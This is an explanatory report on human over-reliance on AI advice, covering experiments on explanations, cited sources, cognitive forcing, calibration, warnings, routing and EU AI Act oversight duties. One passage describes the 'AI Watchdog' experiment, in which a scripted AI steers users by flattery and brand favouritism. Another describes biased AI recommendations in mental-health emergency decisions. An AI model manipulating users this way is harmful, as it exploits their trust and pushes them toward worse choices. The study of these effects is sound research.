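Kim and colleagues gave 308 participants eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to sources from the AI search engine Perplexity, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

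| Theta's response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, much as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. (Participants who saw only an answer followed wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

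Sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, but that result depends on how often the assistant is right. If participants behaved the same way with a better assistant, one that was right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation to the sources would improve their overall accuracy, though they would still follow more of its wrong answers than with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

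Links can affect people even when they don't open them. Some participants said links made Theta's answers more credible, and others took missing links as a warning sign. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although they opened a source only about 28% of the time.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that answers from popular AI search engines often contained inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. If links make an answer more credible to people who don't open them, a citation that doesn't support the claim could do more harm than no citation.

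Confirming that a source exists does not catch every error. In about a quarter of the errors that LawDistrict found in court filings, the filing misrepresented a real case, which a lawyer would discover only by reading the case.

### Contradictions

Sometimes an explanation contradicts the answer it is meant to support. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the Brazil question, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

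Participants followed 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped, but they occurred on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Most participants still accepted an answer they could have disproved with simple arithmetic or by reading the text closely.

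A consistent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right. Of the 21 consistent explanations in the experiment, 12 supported right answers and nine supported wrong ones. If a user rejected every answer with an inconsistent explanation, 57% of the remaining answers would be right, compared with 50% before. This small benefit will shrink if developers train models to write more coherent text without making them more accurate.

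### What makes an explanation a usable check?

An explanation helps a user catch errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. The path through the maze did, because it crossed a wall for every wrong exit and never for a right one. SHAP weights add up to the forecast whether the forecast is right or wrong. A chatbot's supporting details sometimes help, because some false answers depend on a false premise that the user can look up. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT used the wrong board size when answering a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. A participant initially accepted the answer, but corrected it after checking the sources.

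The user must also be able to see the difference without too much effort. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but they didn't reduce over-reliance. Similarly, a link to a 40-page judgment is less useful than a link to the paragraph that supports the claim, and neither helps a reader who can't understand the legal argument. Showing a quotation next to the claim would make the comparison even quicker, but software must copy it directly from the source, because a language model may invent the quotation too.

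An explanation's purpose determines whether it must describe how the model actually works. A user checking one answer can rely on a passage or calculation that the model didn't use, as long as it settles whether the answer is right. But a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know what the model's answers depend on. A chatbot could correctly describe the signs of pneumonia in an X-ray even if its diagnosis depended on the metal token, and the developer would then miss the reason it will fail at another hospital.

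## Can the way people work with a model reduce over-reliance?

A good explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. Designers can instead change the order of the work so that people think about a case before they see or accept the model's output. Researchers call this approach cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments.

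### Thinking before accepting an answer

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

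In two standard versions of the interface, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. One of them also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing versions held the suggestion back:

- **Decide first:** participants made their choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
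- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button.

The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Standard versions | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
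| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance on the first choice, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led to more mistakes when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the reported averages imply that participants found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals with the standard versions and 67% with the forcing versions. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, because the study did not list under-reliance among its measures. If they hold, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about 21% of meals.

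Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions on meals with wrong advice from 2% to 11%. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who already do well and those who don't. But the evidence is mixed, because the two halves gained almost equally on the first choice alone (21 and 17 points).

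Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Only participants with a high need for cognition trusted these versions significantly less and were less willing to use them, although this group seems to have benefited most.

### Forcing with language models

People who use a language model may have to judge a whole plan rather than the name of an ingredient. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group took a short quiz on the assumptions behind the plan. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

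The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore based on a comparison with the what-if exercise, which may have increased over-reliance.

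The accuracy results contradict each other. In the raw figures, the group that did the assumptions exercise was the most accurate, followed by the group that did both exercises, the control group and the what-if group. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report the reverse order. In that analysis, the assumptions exercise cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with the control. The adjustment also reverses the ranking of faulty and error-free plans. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. In that case, the assumptions exercise would have helped considerably. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two orders as consistent and don't resolve the contradiction.

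*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which forcing people to do a writing exercise had no detectable added effect. The 150 participants chatted with an AI that followed a script to steer their choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some participants got a briefing on such tactics beforehand, and others got a warning when a detector flagged one. Half the people in each of these two groups also had to do the writing exercise.

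| Support | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing with writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning with written reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain-warning group differed significantly from the control group, which had no support. Half of the control group chose a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated, compared with 13% of the plain-warning group. Writing a reply may have distracted people from the warning, but the two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that writing did harm. The experiment also studied manipulation rather than unintentional errors, and it did not measure whether warnings made people reject good recommendations.

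*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people assign to language models, mentions an attempt to counter hallucinations by having users read, highlight or formulate something first. It also reports that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

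None of the three experiments described in detail here used decision time as an outcome, although the most obvious drawback of forcing is the time it takes. There is even less evidence for newer ideas. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose showing users several AI agents that openly disagree, so that the user has to judge between them, but they have not tested this on users.

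### Dividing the work

Forcing keeps the person involved in every decision, but people can also hand over some parts of the work and keep others. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic decisions and varied how much help they got with memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked without help. Those who handed over judgment became overconfident, whereas those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident.

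Cheatle and Banks note that underconfidence is a known cause of automation bias. People who hand over most of a task to a model may therefore become more likely to accept whatever it produces. This is an inference from the effect on participants' confidence, which doesn't show how many wrong outputs they accepted or how much time the help saved.

People can also let an AI answer whole questions for them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in 24 trivia matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced players, who chose partners from 16 AI agents. In one part of each match, an AI partner could answer before its human teammates saw what it would say. A wrong answer could lose points, but the team could mute the AI for the rest of the game. One agent was dropped after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ.

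The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AI partners than they would have by leaving them active. These teams gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have given them. Their main mistake was muting too late, which happened in 73% of muting decisions. Teams apparently stopped trusting a partner only after seeing it fail, and by then they had already lost points because of it.

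In the other part, teams gave their own answer, then saw answers from two AI partners and agreed on a final one. Over-reliance was rare with this decide-first order, with teams replacing a right answer with a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. Under-reliance was more common, as teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer. That rate rose to 64.5% when one of the AI partners gave the same wrong answer as the team. A second model can therefore make an error harder to correct if it makes the same error.

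The human–AI teams did better than either people or AI alone, unlike the average combination in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The question writers deliberately mixed material that is hard for people with material that is hard for AI, which favours teamwork. Teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, though they may have learned to pick better partners as well as to use them better. No group saw the AI answers first, so the matches can't show how much the order of answers helped. The researchers did not compare decision times.

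The AI can also describe a case without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when a biased system only flagged a feature of the case.

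This is encouraging for cases where the model is wrong. But a flag that people can easily ignore may help them less when the model is right, and it requires more of the user. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which explanations without recommendations helped people with a high need for cognition more than they helped others.

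### Knowing one's own ability

To decide when to follow a model, people have to compare its accuracy with their own. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to each look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that the person was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs and knew the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

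The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of participants with AI did worse than they would have by copying its answers. Individual gains depended on ability and on calibration, which is how closely people's average confidence matched their accuracy on the faces they judged without AI. The table shows the gains implied by the researchers' statistical model for people one standard deviation above or below average.

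| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| **High ability** | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

People who were weak at the task and knew it gained most from the AI. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, because they overrode it. Underconfident people lost more when it was wrong, because they deferred to it. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 85% will tend to keep their own answers and miss the chance to improve. Someone who is right 85% of the time but believes it is 75% will tend to adopt the AI's answers and become less accurate.

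Caplin and colleagues did not assign people to be well or badly calibrated, so some other trait could explain part of the difference, although adjusting for intelligence test scores barely changed it. They also gave participants no feedback, and they limited decisions to 60 seconds per face but did not study decision time.

If calibration itself causes the gain, improving it should help. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tried the simplest method, telling people how well calibrated they are. Participants predicted 20 people's incomes without AI, learned after each prediction whether they were right, and found out whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. In the first study, 116 of 128 participants were overconfident and only one was underconfident, so there is far less evidence about underconfident users.

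In the second study, 159 people went through the same procedure and then made 20 more predictions. Those who continued without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Accuracy improved among people who got AI advice after deciding for themselves and among those whose advice was adapted to their calibration. Deciding first also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

Cau and Spano attribute these gains to participants agreeing too readily with the AI and adopting its confidence, without assessing its advice critically. This weakens the case for having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Deciding first may have reduced over-reliance in decisions about meals, but people can still abandon their first answer for a wrong one. Cau and Spano cite other experiments in which deciding first made people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

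Longer training might work better. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which practice improved people's calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. Those studies trained people to judge probabilities in general, so they don't show that the training carries over to working with a model.

### Warnings, training and incentives

A general warning tells people that a model makes mistakes but not which answers are wrong, so those who take it seriously can only become more sceptical of everything. This happened when Li and colleagues warned participants about an overconfident AI, and the participants rejected more of its correct suggestions too. The warning in *AI Watchdog* worked better, probably because it was tied to a particular message. Such warnings depend on software that can detect the problem, which for hallucinations means identifying answers that are likely to be false.

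The evidence for AI literacy training is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive such training. But the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all completed it and still did much worse with flawed recommendations than with sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues is also discouraging, because participants with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

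Trainers can let people experience a decision aid's errors instead of telling people about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The extra checking did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis, and it should also take more time. The sample was small, and the aid was a conventional program whose diagnoses students could verify on the spot.

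Paying people for accuracy can also encourage checking. In the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment made participants more careful, but most of their answers were still wrong. An incentive helps only if people can find the error, and these participants had no easy way to do that.

### Second readings, routing and withheld predictions

Organisations can also add a second reader, so that less depends on one person's vigilance. If each reader misses half of the model's errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter. The second reader doubles the human time, and much of the benefit disappears if both readers see the same wrong suggestion, because it tends to pull both towards the same mistake.

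Routing uses people's time more selectively. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Swedish trial of routing with about 80,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two readers. Radiologists in this group made 44% fewer readings and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. They could also see the software's risk scores, so the trial tests the whole arrangement rather than routing alone. It also doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

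Each case could also go to either a person or a model, rather than both. Caplin and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' performance, although the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The radiologists used the AI's predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can correct this mistake, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

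People can also make better decisions when software withholds its weakest predictions. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) studied people who judged wildlife photographs that an AI had passed on to them. Participants who knew that the AI had deferred to them were more accurate when they did not see its prediction than when they did.

Both routing and withholding depend on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol never stated less than 90% confidence, so a company that sent only answers below 90% to a person would have sent none.

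### Does awareness work? Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, known as automation bias.

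The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

There is little evidence that awareness alone reduces over-reliance. In Cau and Spano's experiment, telling people about their own overconfidence did not improve their later decisions. The one intervention that worked in *AI Watchdog* led people to follow fewer manipulative recommendations, but they did not report being more aware of manipulation. The Illinois lawyer who filed invented case law did so after publishing on the dangers of unverified AI.

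*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes some over-reliance to limited time and attention, which may lead people to accept an output without checking it even when they don't particularly trust the system. A clerk who understands automation bias but has 20 seconds for each application will still have to accept most of what the system recommends.

Article 14 requires more than awareness in one case. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other high-risk systems, the article sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong outputs. A provider could measure how often they do by inserting known errors and counting how many the overseers accept. It could also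 record how many correct outputs they reject and how long they take.
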